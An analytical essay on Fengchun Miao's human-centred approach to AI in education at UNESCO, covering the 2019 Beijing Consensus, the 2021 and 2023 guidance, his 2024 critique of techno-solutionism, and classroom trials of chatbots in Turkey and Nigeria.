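# Fengchun Miao's human-centred view of AI in education and his critique of techno-solutionism

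## Miao's role at UNESCO and his position from 2019 to 2022

Fengchun Miao (苗逢春) is a specialist in educational technology. Since 2011, he has led the work on digital tools in schools at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO began its formal work on AI in education in 2019, and Miao co-wrote its main guidance on the subject. He holds that AI in schools must serve the people there, especially teachers and the pupils who tend to get new technology last, and that technology alone does not solve the social problems of education.

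Miao came to these views while working to bring computers into classrooms. He was previously Director-General of the National Research Centre for Computer Education at China's Ministry of Education, where he was responsible for technology policy and the standards for what pupils learn about computing, according to *Fengchun Miao*, a speaker's biography from the Council of Europe. At UNESCO he headed the Unit for ICT (information and communication technology) in Education, which by 2021 had become the Unit for Technology and AI in Education. He is also a professor at Beijing Normal University, on leave according to *Fengchun Miao*, a profile from the Qatari education body WISE.

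His present title is less clear. In 2025 the University of Jordan's *Keynote Speakers* listed him as "Lead, AI and Futures of Education" at UNESCO headquarters. The University of Hong Kong's *AI Competencies for Schools and Higher Education Institutions* (2026), the notice for a keynote he gave on 15 May 2026, gives him two titles: chief of the Paris unit, and "Chief Education" of UNESCO's International Institute for STEM Education (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in Shanghai. Wu and Wang (2026), in *UNESCO cherishes partnership with China, highlighting STEM education*, date the institute's inauguration to September 2025. Wang (2026), in *Institute to boost STEM education*, reports that it formally began operating when its board first met, the day before Miao's Hong Kong keynote. A Dubai conference in September 2026 still billed him as chief in Paris, but the biography in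 MENA HELF's *Global Challenges, Local Impact* repeats phrases from the older Council of Europe text, including "future e-schools", so it is weak evidence. Most likely Miao took up the Shanghai post around the time the institute opened, either in place of the Paris one or alongside it.

### Whose words they are

Little of what is presented as Miao's view is his alone. UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019) is the outcome document of a conference, and its "we" refers to 50 ministers and vice ministers and about 500 other delegates, from governments, UN agencies, universities, civil society and the private sector. Miao's unit was the contact point for the text, and WISE credits him with leading its development and adoption. Even so, the text is poor evidence of what Miao himself believes, because so many parties had to accept it.

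The 2021 guidance for policy-makers and the report on a December 2022 forum both name their authors and carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not commit UNESCO. Miao is the first author of both, but Wayne Holmes, a British researcher on AI in education, co-wrote them. Several of the sharpest passages in the 2021 guidance are based on Holmes's earlier publications, so those passages should not be credited to Miao alone. Only Miao's talks are entirely his own, and he spends much of them describing UNESCO's programmes.

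A human-centred approach is the principle that technology in education must protect human dignity and rights and strengthen human capacities. Human agency is the ability of learners and teachers to think, choose and act for themselves instead of leaving this to a machine. Techno-solutionism is the assumption that technology alone can solve deep social problems, such as a shortage of teachers. Miao made his full case against techno-solutionism in 2024, but much of the reasoning was in print by 2021.

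### The Beijing Consensus of 2019

UNESCO and the Chinese government jointly organised the conference, which met in Beijing from 16 to 18 May 2019 under the motto "Planning education in the AI era: Lead the leap". Most of the 44 paragraphs it produced are recommendations that governments should "consider". The delegates wanted ministries to plan for AI across the whole education system: to fit it into existing policy, fund it and weigh it against other priorities, retrain teachers, run school-wide pilots, and teach AI literacy without neglecting reading and arithmetic.

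Paragraph 7 contains the human-centred principle that people should control the development of AI, that its use should enhance human capacities, and that its design should be ethical, transparent and open to audit. Paragraph 12 applies this to teachers. Human interaction must stay at the core of education, and governments should be aware that "teachers cannot be displaced by machines" and protect teachers' rights and working conditions.

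The line about displacement is doubtful as a statement of fact, because a ministry that is short of money can replace teachers with software even if children learn less. Protection for teachers would have to come from the clause on rights and working conditions, but that clause sets no standard that a government could be held to, such as a staffing level or a list of tasks that a person must do.

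The document is also more favourable to AI than its later reputation suggests. The delegates committed to the "systematic integration of AI and education" and recommended AI for adaptive learning and large-scale remote assessment. Yet in paragraph 31 they conceded that systematic studies of the effects were lacking. They said ministries should apply tools where the benefits "clearly outweigh the risks", but it is hard to see how a ministry would know this without such studies. At the December 2022 forum, China's education minister cited the Consensus as a document that promotes the integration of AI into teaching, while Miao and his co-authors, reporting on the same forum, quoted the paragraph on teachers.

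The delegates said very little about companies. UNESCO's text mentions the private sector as a participant in the conference, a possible source of funds and a partner for cooperation, but it places no duty on companies by name. The delegates called for ethical and auditable design without specifying who must provide it, and they left it to governments to ensure responsible development through regulation. They warned about data ownership and privacy but not about firms that profit from pupils' data, and they set no rules for how schools should buy AI products. On the AI divide, the gap between people and countries that can use and shape AI and those that cannot, they asked international organisations to monitor the problem using data that countries volunteer. Industry representatives helped to adopt the text, which may have limited how far it could go.

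### The 2021 guidance for policy-makers

The delegates in Beijing had asked UNESCO for guidelines, and two years later Miao, Holmes and colleagues (2021) supplied them in *AI and education*. The other two authors, Ronghuai Huang and Hui Zhang, worked at Beijing Normal University, and the Weidong Group, a Chinese company, paid for the publication. The foreword, by UNESCO's Assistant Director-General Stefania Giannini, is about "enormous potential", but Miao and his co-authors are much less enthusiastic.

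Other researchers had sorted educational AI by its user: the system, the student or the teacher. Miao, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *人工智能与教育*, the Chinese edition, sort it instead by four needs that a policy-maker might have:

- managing and delivering education
- learning and assessment
- empowering teachers and improving teaching
- lifelong learning

They add that planning should start from local needs over the medium and long term, and not from what the market offers.

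They expect AI to help managers, learners and teachers in different ways. In management, the Open University in Britain uses its records to predict which students may fail, so that tutors can step in early. For learners, AI can adjust exercises to the individual, help people read material in other languages, or let a sick child attend class through a telepresence robot. For teachers, it can sort the hundreds of posts in an online course forum and answer the simple ones. Their most hopeful passage imagines an AI companion for lifelong learning that would help a person decide what to learn, and where and how, throughout life, though they found no commercial product of the kind and little research.

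Most of the money and most of the pupils were in intelligent tutoring systems. These systems take a student through a structured subject like mathematics one step at a time. They estimate from each response what the student has understood, then adjust the difficulty of the next task and offer hints. Miao and colleagues counted more than 60 commercial versions. Their main complaint is that the systems personalise only the route to the same prescribed content, without taking the student's own aims into account. They accept that some systems built by researchers compare well with whole-class teaching, but they found little robust evidence for commercial developers' claims.

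They also describe how such a system tends to keep the teacher at a desk, watching a dashboard, because walking around means losing sight of the data. In response, researchers developed augmented-reality glasses that show each student's results above the student's head. Miao and his co-authors call this clever, but point out that it solves a problem created only by another use of AI.

Automated essay marking is the best example Miao and his co-authors give of a hidden drawback. The software saves teachers hours of tedious work, but students can fool some of it with long, meaningless sentences. Teachers also learn what each student has and has not grasped by reading the essays, and they may never get that knowledge if software does the reading. Miao and his co-authors doubt the wider trend of automating one task after another. They say it could reduce the perceived need for teachers to almost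 nothing, an aim they regard as a misunderstanding of the teacher's social role.

They name risks beyond the classroom, starting with who owns data, who profits from it, and whether children can give meaningful consent. Outside Europe, fewer than 30% of countries had comprehensive data protection laws. Algorithms may be biased against particular groups of students. Some schools had installed cameras that sorted pupils' faces into seven emotions and alerted the teacher when a child seemed distracted, and pupils reported feeling constantly watched. In October 2019, Chinese regulators introduced rules on such devices, including parental consent, which halted their use in Chinese schools, at least for a time. The authors also object on grounds of agency, because a student who follows a fixed path through small pieces of content, with little human contact, has less and less to decide.

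Companies, barely mentioned in 2019, now receive more attention. The authors write about the exploitation of data for commercial gain and about "ethics washing", meaning that technology firms take up ethics to keep regulators away. They see power and profit becoming concentrated in a few firms in a few countries, and expect AI in education to widen existing inequalities unless governments intervene. They also explain how the AI divide can reinforce itself. People without a decent internet connection produce little data, so developers train their systems on everyone else's, and the resulting tools suit the unconnected less well. However, the authors raise what private developers owe to schools and pupils only as an item in a list of open ethical questions. The 2023 guidance is more definite about providers, the companies and bodies that build AI systems or offer them as a service.

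A short passage on the teacher shortage comes closest to the later critique of techno-solutionism. UNESCO estimated in 2016 that the world needed to recruit 68.8 million more teachers to achieve universal primary and secondary schooling by 2030. Miao and colleagues write that access to education remains "predominantly a political and social issue", and that AI may help but is unlikely to be the solution. Tools that replace what teachers do might be a short-term fix where teachers are scarce but make the long-term problem worse.

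This argument is plausible but so far untested. A government that believes it has found a substitute for teachers has less reason to train and pay them, so the shortage persists. But a village with no teacher must choose between a machine and nothing, at least for some years, and the authors do not estimate what children there would gain or lose.

### Digital humanism and the forum of December 2022

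In November 2022, East China Normal University published a keynote by Miao, *ICI International Conference║Report Shared by UNESCO Feng Chunmiao* (Miao, 2022), with a note that the content was his personal opinion. In it, he called his position "digital humanism" and mentioned that he had published an article in Chinese on it. The English is rough and the title misprints his name, so the exact wording is not very reliable, but the line of thought is clear enough.

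Miao contrasted "value rationalism" with "instrumental rationalism". On the instrumental view, which he associated with economic organisations such as the OECD, education produces human resources for the economy. He wanted policy to begin instead from the worth of human beings and to use technology only to serve their purposes. His human-centred vision was therefore an alternative to an economy-centred one. He added that it does not put humanity above everything else, since people should also be ready to make sacrifices for the ecosystems they live in.

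He also observed that "digital private governance" was emerging, as technology moved the management and provision of teaching away from central control. He proposed balancing public policy with decentralised governance, but did not say which should take priority when they conflict. This position was milder than the one he and Holmes had signed the year before.

Within weeks he chaired a session at the fourth International Forum on AI and Education, held on 5 and 6 December 2022 with 97 speakers and the theme "steering AI to empower teachers". He wrote the forum's report, *International forum on AI and education* (Miao, Shiohira and colleagues, 2023), with Kelly Shiohira and Zaahedah Vally of the South African organisation JET Education Services, and again with Holmes.

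In their introduction, they note that developers had given most of their attention to tools for learners, while the tools made for teachers mostly took over routine tasks such as marking, administration and answering repeated questions. They argue that tools with no purpose beyond saving time can "interfere with teacher-student relationships and undermine teacher agency". They do not explain how there, but the 2021 passage on marking provides an explanation. Routine tasks often bring teachers into contact with students, and what a teacher learns from that contact informs the next decision about what to teach and to whom. A teacher who loses enough of this contact ends up carrying out decisions that a system has prepared. They prefer tools that make new kinds of teaching possible and add to a teacher's expertise.

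The word "only" matters because the report does not object to saving time as such. A teacher who saves an hour and spends it with struggling pupils has gained agency on any sensible reading. The report has no data on whether teachers get to keep that hour, but its final chapter notes that they could lose it if administrators assume AI lightens the load and make classes bigger.

That chapter, "Considerations for the future", gives the authors' own conclusions. They noticed that many countries at the forum were considering using AI to automate teachers' work or hold teachers more closely to account, and that one speaker had raised replacing them entirely. They question the premise behind many products, that teachers need help to see which pupils are struggling or bored, and suspect that some tools are "solutions without problems". Poor results can come from hunger, missing textbooks, duties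 at home, a language the child does not speak well, or bad teaching. Depending on the causes, they write, AI might solve the problem outright, help alongside other measures, or have nothing to offer. They also grant that where literacy and numeracy are very low, AI could help pupils a good deal in mastering the basics. Their argument is for identifying the causes of poor results before buying AI, rather than for rejecting it outright.

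Two speakers used the harder language about companies and colonialism. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh, who opened the session that Miao chaired, argued that private firms and investors were driving AI into schools and so held much of the power over which products schools would use. One of his examples was a London think tank's scheme to use pupils' data to identify "super teachers", whom parents could then book for remote tutoring. He wanted the forum to treat AI as "a political project". John Traxler of the University of Wolverhampton defined colonialism as the domination and exploitation of one community by a more powerful one. He said that it could be digital as well as military or economic, and asked whose view of knowledge was built into learning platforms. Neither speaker was typical of the forum. Shi Yuanchun, a Chinese university president, recommended AI that monitors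 pupils' behaviour in real time to detect who is asleep or inattentive, and the authors remark drily that she mentioned no ethical issues.

Miao and colleagues make part of this argument themselves. They warn against a "profit-driven deficit view of teachers" and list powerful commercial interests among the things that nobody should overlook. They repeat Traxler's questions as important for policy-makers and add that poorer countries risk supplying the raw data and then buying the finished products, while receiving little of the profit. To counter this, they recommend investing in those countries' infrastructure and expertise. In the final chapter, they do not repeat Williamson's call for open political conflict with corporate interests. Nor do they propose there that companies should have to disclose what data they train their tools on, although they say that decision-makers need this information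 and that most companies do not yet provide it.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week before the forum. A few speakers already saw what generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, might do to essays and homework, but they had few concrete suggestions for teachers.

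## The 2023 guidance on commercial providers, unequal access and learners' autonomy

The delegates in Beijing, and Miao and his co-authors in 2021, wrote about AI systems that a ministry or school would choose, buy and install. But after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, a teenager with a phone could get an essay from a general-purpose chatbot at home, and the school had no say in which product the teenager used or what the company did with the conversation. Some schools and universities banned ChatGPT, mainly because they feared cheating, while others cautiously welcomed it.

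UNESCO responded on 7 September 2023 with *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*. Miao led the drafting and Holmes co-wrote it, so the argument is again theirs jointly. According to Beijing Normal University's web page about the guidance, new versions of the tools appeared faster than many countries could adapt their rules. This left gaps in privacy protection, and institutions were not ready to check the tools themselves. Miao and Holmes knew of only one country, China, with official rules written specifically for generative AI.

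### What providers take and what they owe

Most of Miao and Holmes's complaints about providers follow from how the models work. Developers train a text model on a huge body of writing, much of it taken from the internet, usually without asking its owners. The model then composes an answer by predicting one likely word after another. Training produces billions of numbers, called parameters, and nobody can pick out the ones that came from a particular book or blog. EU law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, but Miao and Holmes point out that a company cannot remove that data from a model it has already trained.

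The parameters also make the models hard to explain. A company could publish all its code and still be unable to say why its model gave one pupil a particular answer. A teacher who suspects bias has no reliable chain of reasoning to inspect and can only compare outputs. Pupils also supply data whenever they type into a chatbot. Miao and Holmes want them to know what the tool collects, what happens to that data and how it may affect their education and lives.

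Miao and Holmes list about ten duties for providers, whereas the Beijing Consensus had put none on companies by name. The first is human accountability, the rule that an identifiable person or body, never the AI system, answers for a decision made with AI. A provider should also prove that its training data came from legal sources, and collect personal information only with explicit and informed consent. It should tell regulators where its data came from, how much there was and what methods its models use. It should label machine-made content, state whom a tool is suitable for, disclose the tool's known limits and give people a way to complain. It should also help prevent users from becoming over-reliant on the tool or addicted to it.

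Requiring providers to explain their models is somewhat at odds with saying that nobody can explain them. The requirement is reasonable if it covers only data and methods, which providers do know. Such disclosure would let a regulator see, for example, that a training set contained almost nothing in Swahili, but a parent could not learn from it why a chatbot gave a child bad advice.

Miao and Holmes treated using illegal sources and using people's work without consent as more or less the same problem, but a US court later separated the two. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the AI company Anthropic did not need authors' permission to train its models on books it had lawfully bought, but that it had no right to build a library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Under that ruling, a provider can meet the duty to use legal sources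 and still use people's work without their consent.

### The steps for governments and the minimum age

Miao and Holmes ask governments to take seven steps:

1. Adopt a general data protection law.
2. Fund an AI strategy that covers the whole of government.
3. Put specific rules on the ethics of AI into force.
4. Adjust or enforce copyright law to deal with AI-generated content.
5. Write rules for generative AI itself.
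6. Train people to use it properly in education and research.
7. Study what it will do to education and research in the long term.

An education ministry can do little about the first five on its own because they depend on parliaments and other ministries. A minister who wants to act this year can work only on training and research.

Miao and Holmes then divide the work of regulation. Governments coordinate their agencies, classify the risks and enforce the law. Providers have the duties described above. Schools and universities audit the tools they use as far as they can, watch for long-term effects on critical thinking and creativity, and consider setting their own age limit. They also share responsibility for validation with public authorities, which means checking independently that a tool is safe, fair, affordable and suited to teaching before it is adopted. Individual users should know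 the terms they agree to, use the tools ethically and report illegal ones.

This division of duties is weakest in what it expects of schools. A school cannot audit a model whose maker keeps the training data secret, so its duty means little until the provider has met its own. Individual users are in a similar position, because many are children who will agree to any terms to use the chatbot.

Miao and Holmes propose a minimum age of 13 for independent conversations with a chatbot. When UNESCO announced the guidance, it described this more broadly, as an age limit for AI tools in the classroom. ChatGPT's terms of use already set a minimum age of 13 and required parental permission up to 18, so the proposal required nothing new of OpenAI. Miao and Holmes mention that many commentators consider 13 too young and prefer 16, but they leave it to each country to debate a higher limit. They also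 doubt that letting users state their own age is enough. They want the law to make providers responsible for checking age, and parents responsible for monitoring the conversations of children below the minimum age.

### Who can build the models, and whose views they carry

Building a large model takes vast amounts of data and computing power. Miao and Holmes wrote that hardly anyone had both except the largest technology companies and a few economies, mainly the United States and China and, to a lesser extent, Europe. The 2021 guidance had already described how such a lead reinforces itself through data, and in 2023 Miao and Holmes added that it affects what pupils read.

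A text model tends to repeat sequences of words that were common in its training data, which contains many mainstream opinions and hardly anything from communities with little presence online. If a pupil in Malawi asks a chatbot what makes a good marriage, the answer will probably reflect the views of the people who write most on the internet. Miao and Holmes fear that the standards built into the models will colonise regions that are poor in data, and that pupils everywhere will meet a narrower range of opinion.

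Since then, using a model has become far cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. Estimates vary a good deal with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about 24-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3-fold on another.

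At the lower price, a school would pay about $1.60 a year for a pupil who asked 20 such questions on each of 200 school days. At the January 2025 price, it would have paid $1,200. School questions differ from physics exam questions, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay. Still, the price of the AI itself is probably not what keeps most pupils from using it now.

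Getting online is a bigger obstacle. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people were still offline. About 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. A cheaper model doesn't help a school without electricity or a signal. Cheap AI may even widen the gap between places that lack both and everyone else, because it makes being online more useful.

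The evidence since 2023 mostly supports Miao and Holmes on who builds the models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places six companies in the top tier of a March 2026 ranking based on users' votes, and all six are American or Chinese. None are from Europe, which Miao and Holmes had included with a qualification.

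The main evidence on the other side comes from open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. A ministry or university could tune such a model to its own curriculum and run it without sending pupils' data abroad, which was much harder to imagine in 2023. But somebody else would still have chosen the texts used to train the original model. None of the five tests behind Epoch AI's price figures measures how well a model handles a language with little writing online, so the fall in prices does not reduce the worry about languages and views.

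### Ready answers

Miao and Holmes warn that generative AI could weaken human agency, because they expect people to come to rely on it without intending to. A pupil who asks it for an essay outline gets a good one at once and never has to decide what the essay is about or what comes first. Writing is partly a way of putting one's thoughts in order, and a pupil who skips this step may not develop that skill. Miao and Holmes accept that AI can challenge and extend people's thinking, but say it should not "usurp" it. They want governments to prevent its use where it would deprive learners of the chance to observe, experiment, argue with other people and reason for themselves.

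The last chapter of the 2023 guidance leaves open whether, in the long run, people could hand basic thinking and skills over to AI and concentrate on higher-order work with what it produces. It suggests that writing lessons may come to focus on prompts and on judging the output. Leaving this question open is odd after the earlier warnings, because a pupil needs to know something about a subject, and probably to have written about it, before being able to judge a machine's essay on it.

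Miao and Holmes list possible classroom uses in tables, under the heading "potential but unproven". One is a chatbot that serves as a teaching assistant, answering students' individual questions and finding resources for them in any subject with well-structured problems. Students need enough prior knowledge to verify the answers and spot misinformation, so Miao and Holmes think this use may suit universities better than schools. They also require the teacher to understand the problems thoroughly, monitor the conversations and help students check doubtful answers. The risks they list are misinformation and a loss of human guidance, which could weaken the relationship between teacher and student, especially for children. A teacher with 30 pupils cannot follow 30 conversations at once, so much of this monitoring would probably not happen in an ordinary class.

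### The trial in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested something close to this use in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). In the autumn of 2023, they randomly divided about 50 mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students, into three groups. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems, then took an exam on very similar problems without any help.

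The groups differed only during the practice period. One group had its books and notes. Another had GPT Base, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a chat window much like ChatGPT's. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with longer instructions to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students who had books but no AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the book group, a drop of 5.4 points out of 100 from an average of 32. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the book group.

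In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and copied from it. Students most often asked the chatbot for the answer. Its mistakes could also have taught them wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. However, its errors of logic lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions.

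This supports Miao and Holmes's general warning, but it also shows a gap in their table. For a chatbot assistant, they ask the teacher to help students check doubtful answers. That guards against misinformation, but in this trial students were harmed more by copying answers, right or wrong, without working through them. The tool's design protected against this, but teachers had to spend a good deal of time writing out the solutions and likely mistakes for every problem. Miao and Holmes hoped for models specially trained for education, but here a well-written prompt was enough to prevent most of the harm, though it did not produce any gain over books and notes.

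Students also misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. That is a problem for any policy that relies on learners to notice when they depend too much on AI. The trial is also relevant to access, because both tools narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but it returned in the exam.

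The trial was limited to one school, where more than three-quarters of the students in the main sample had two parents with degrees and 62% had private tutoring. Students took the exam straight after the practice, so the trial did not measure what they remembered a month later or the effects of the years of reliance that worry Miao and Holmes.

Later studies mostly agree that the design of the tool matters. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a randomised trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, tested structured AI support inside a mathematics program. It reports that pupils with this support worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but recovered better from their mistakes. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of disadvantaged students, found that an AI mentor barred from giving answers could help them manage their own learning. In *Learning outcomes with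 GenAI in the classroom* (2025), Microsoft, itself a provider, accepts much of the warning. It reviews studies where general-purpose chatbots, used without such support, harmed memory and critical thinking.

Teachers may be open to the same temptation. Alp Sungu, who co-authored the Turkish trial, later followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a private school chain in Turkey. He told FutureEd's *From the Field* that teachers were potentially using AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little input from them, and that the quality suffered.

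### What has changed in the technology

Some of what Miao and Holmes wrote about AI's abilities is now out of date. They said that text models repeat patterns without understanding them and cannot produce new content about the real world. They also expected frequent errors, which was fair in 2023, given GPT-4's score of 51% on school mathematics. But according to Stanford HAI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. The claim about new content is also out of date. In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported using a language model to find new solutions to an open problem in mathematics, and AI has produced many original proofs since.

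Better models do little to weaken the case for protecting learners' autonomy, because it never depended on the answers being wrong. If anything, they make the problem worse. The Turkish students copied from a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, and a pupil whose chatbot is nearly always right has even less reason to check its work or attempt the problem alone. A meta-analysis of studies in higher education, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between students who used older and newer versions of ChatGPT, although the newer versions were much better at reasoning.

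## The 2024 argument against techno-solutionism

In 2024, Miao and Sobhi Tawil, who directed Miao's division at UNESCO, published a short article on how much of their budgets ministries should spend on technology. Ministries can still decide this for themselves, whereas schools had little control over the chatbots that Miao and Holmes wrote about in 2023. *Steering the Digital Transformation of Education* appeared in the first issue of the journal *Frontiers of Digital Education*. It presents the argument as UNESCO's approach, so, like the earlier guidance, the argument is not Miao's alone. Miao and Tawil both sat on the journal's boards, though other editors handled the peer review.

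### From the definition to the budget

Tawil and Miao accept technology in schools. They begin with the concern that a government discriminates against poor children if it moves learning online when those children cannot take part. In mid-2021, some 826 million learners, half of those who could not attend school in person, had no computer at home. A smartphone in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa cost more than 40% of the average monthly income.

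Governments should therefore widen access but avoid techno-solutionism, the assumption that engrained social problems "can only be resolved by technology alone", as Tawil and Miao put it. This combines two claims: that only technology will work, and that it needs no help. Few ministers or companies would openly say either, which makes the position easy to refute. The definition is more useful for describing how budgets are spent, since a ministry that never says tablets can replace teachers may still buy tablets in a year when it hires no teachers.

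Tawil and Miao want governments to finance the human and social side of education properly before they consider what digital tools could add. Money spent on devices could have paid for toilets, desks, books or a safe classroom. They probably want a ministry to compare what a digital programme would achieve with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Taken literally, "before" would stop most poor countries from buying any technology for decades, because they will not have enough teachers until then, and Tawil and Miao also ask governments to connect schools and expand online learning. They call for "cost-value evaluations" before any major investment, but do not describe how to carry one out.

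Their figures come from UNESCO's *Global education monitoring report, 2023* (2023), which an independent team wrote and whose opinions do not bind UNESCO. In the scenario they cite, low-income countries would get some shared devices without internet, and lower-middle-income countries would connect every school. This would cost $21 billion a year from 2024 to 2030 to set up and $12 billion a year to run. It would also increase these countries' funding gap for meeting their education targets by 50%.

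The last figure does not obviously follow from the others. The Global Partnership for Education (2023), a fund for schooling in poorer countries, puts the existing gap at $97 billion a year. The extra $33 billion is about a third of that, not half, and Tawil and Miao do not explain the difference. Even a third is a lot for governments that cannot close the present gap. The estimates also depend heavily on how ambitious the plan is. UNESCO puts the cost of maintaining connectivity for education in poor countries at $1 billion a day. That is about 30 times the running cost above, so it presumably refers to the report's most ambitious scenario, which connects homes as well as schools.

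### What a purchase commits a ministry to

Tawil and Miao also cite an estimate that the initial investment in education technology is 25% or less of its eventual cost. Panama's education ministry recently announced that it would spend $26.6 million on 54,000 laptops with built-in AI for public-school teachers, or about $490 each (*China Youth Daily*, 2026). If this is at most a quarter of the lifetime cost, as the estimate suggests, the ministry will need at least another $79.8 million for things like repairs, software and training. Over five years, that comes to about $16 million a year, or nearly $300 a year for each teacher. The ministry may have budgeted for some of this already.

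But the 25% estimate is hard to reconcile with the global figures. Over seven years, set-up at $21 billion a year comes to $147 billion and running costs come to $84 billion, so set-up would take nearly two-thirds of the money. The two estimates may cover different things, since a national network is expensive to build, while a laptop is fairly cheap to buy but expensive to keep in use. A ministry would do better to treat the 25% figure as a warning about running costs and work out its own costs.

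Generative AI makes those costs harder to predict. *Budgeting for AI in education*, a September 2026 World Bank article by Michael Trucano and Noah Yarrow, describes how schools first bought hardware and software outright, then paid subscriptions, and now face charges that depend on use. A ministry wastes money on a subscription if nobody uses the product, but it can overspend on metered AI because the product is popular. The steep fall in the price of each answer helps, but ministries must still pay for repairs and training, and they cannot easily forecast how many questions their pupils will ask.

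### Tests for commercial products

Tawil and Miao fear that schools will come to depend on companies' software and that whole education systems could end up in private hands. They therefore want governments to set up a way of validating commercial products, with help from independent researchers. A product should pass at least these tests:

- **Do no harm:** it advances human dignity, agency, safety, inclusion, equity and gender equality, and does not undermine them.
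- **Affordability:** its price is reasonable for local incomes and government revenues.
- **Availability:** the infrastructure it needs is already in place.
- **Accessibility:** learners can use it if they have disabilities, speak minority languages or have had to leave their homes.
- **Scalability:** the ministry has costed and planned for the hidden long-term expenses.

The examiners should also check whether a ministry can easily customise the product, adjust the cost to match, and upgrade it or connect it to newer systems.

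The availability test alone would exclude many products from many schools. A Senegalese minister told a conference in 2026 that only 5% of institutions in his country had adequate internet, *China Youth Daily* reported.

None of the five tests covers whether pupils learn more. Tawil and Miao mention effectiveness only in the cost comparison, as one possible benefit among several, so a cheap, harmless and accessible app that teaches nothing could pass. The "do no harm" test is also hard to apply. In the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, one version of a chatbot harmed learning, while another version using the same model did not. Examiners would have to test the product as pupils use it, and test it again whenever the provider changes it. Tawil and Miao do not say how often to repeat the check, or what a ministry should do if a product fails after schools have bought it.

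### The case for AI where teachers are scarce

Someone can reject techno-solutionism completely and still think AI tutoring is a good use of scarce money. The main reason to think so is the teacher shortage. UNESCO estimates that the world will need 44 million more teachers by 2030, according to *‘We need to dismantle the myths’ surrounding AI in education*, a January 2026 UN News interview with Shafika Isaacs, chief of UNESCO's Section for Technology and AI in Education. Isaacs considers it a misconception that education systems are so broken that only algorithms can fix them.

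The estimate shows that demand for teachers is not disappearing, but it can also support the case for AI. Countries would have to find almost 9 million additional teachers a year to meet this demand. Many will not manage this, and the 2021 guidance includes no estimate of what AI could do for their pupils in the meantime.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria provides some of the best evidence that AI could help. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested an after-school English programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. The pupils were typically 15. About half of those eligible signed up, and a lottery gave 657 of them a place and assigned 671 to a comparison group that had only normal lessons.

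The programme had twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. A teacher began each session with a prepared prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. The teacher then walked around to keep the pupils on task, but did not teach the material.

Pupils with a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the comparison group. That would move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. They also did 0.21 standard deviations better in the schools' own English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. By comparison, the median effect in a review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries was 0.10.

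De Simone and colleagues calculate that the programme produced the equivalent of one and a half to two ordinary years of schooling, or 3.2 years for every $100 spent. These figures reflect how little pupils learn in an ordinary year as well as how much the chatbot helped. If the calculation uses the gain of 0.31 standard deviations on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, an ordinary year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2.

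The trial has several weaknesses. Only 64% of the pupils with a place (422) and 50% of the comparison group (337) took the final test. The pupils who remained in the two groups were similar in age, family background and earlier marks, but they may have differed in motivation. The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) records that another World Bank team reproduced the calculations in December 2025, but this does not solve the problem of the missing pupils. The result also depends a good deal on one large school. Without it, the effect on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16. However, some pupils in the comparison group got into the sessions anyway, which would make the measured effect too small.

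The larger problem for a ministry deciding how to spend its money is that the comparison group received no extra lessons, while the other students had up to 18 more hours of teacher-supervised English. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of extra time. To show that AI was the better purchase, the researchers would have needed a third group that spent the same hours with a teacher or with books.

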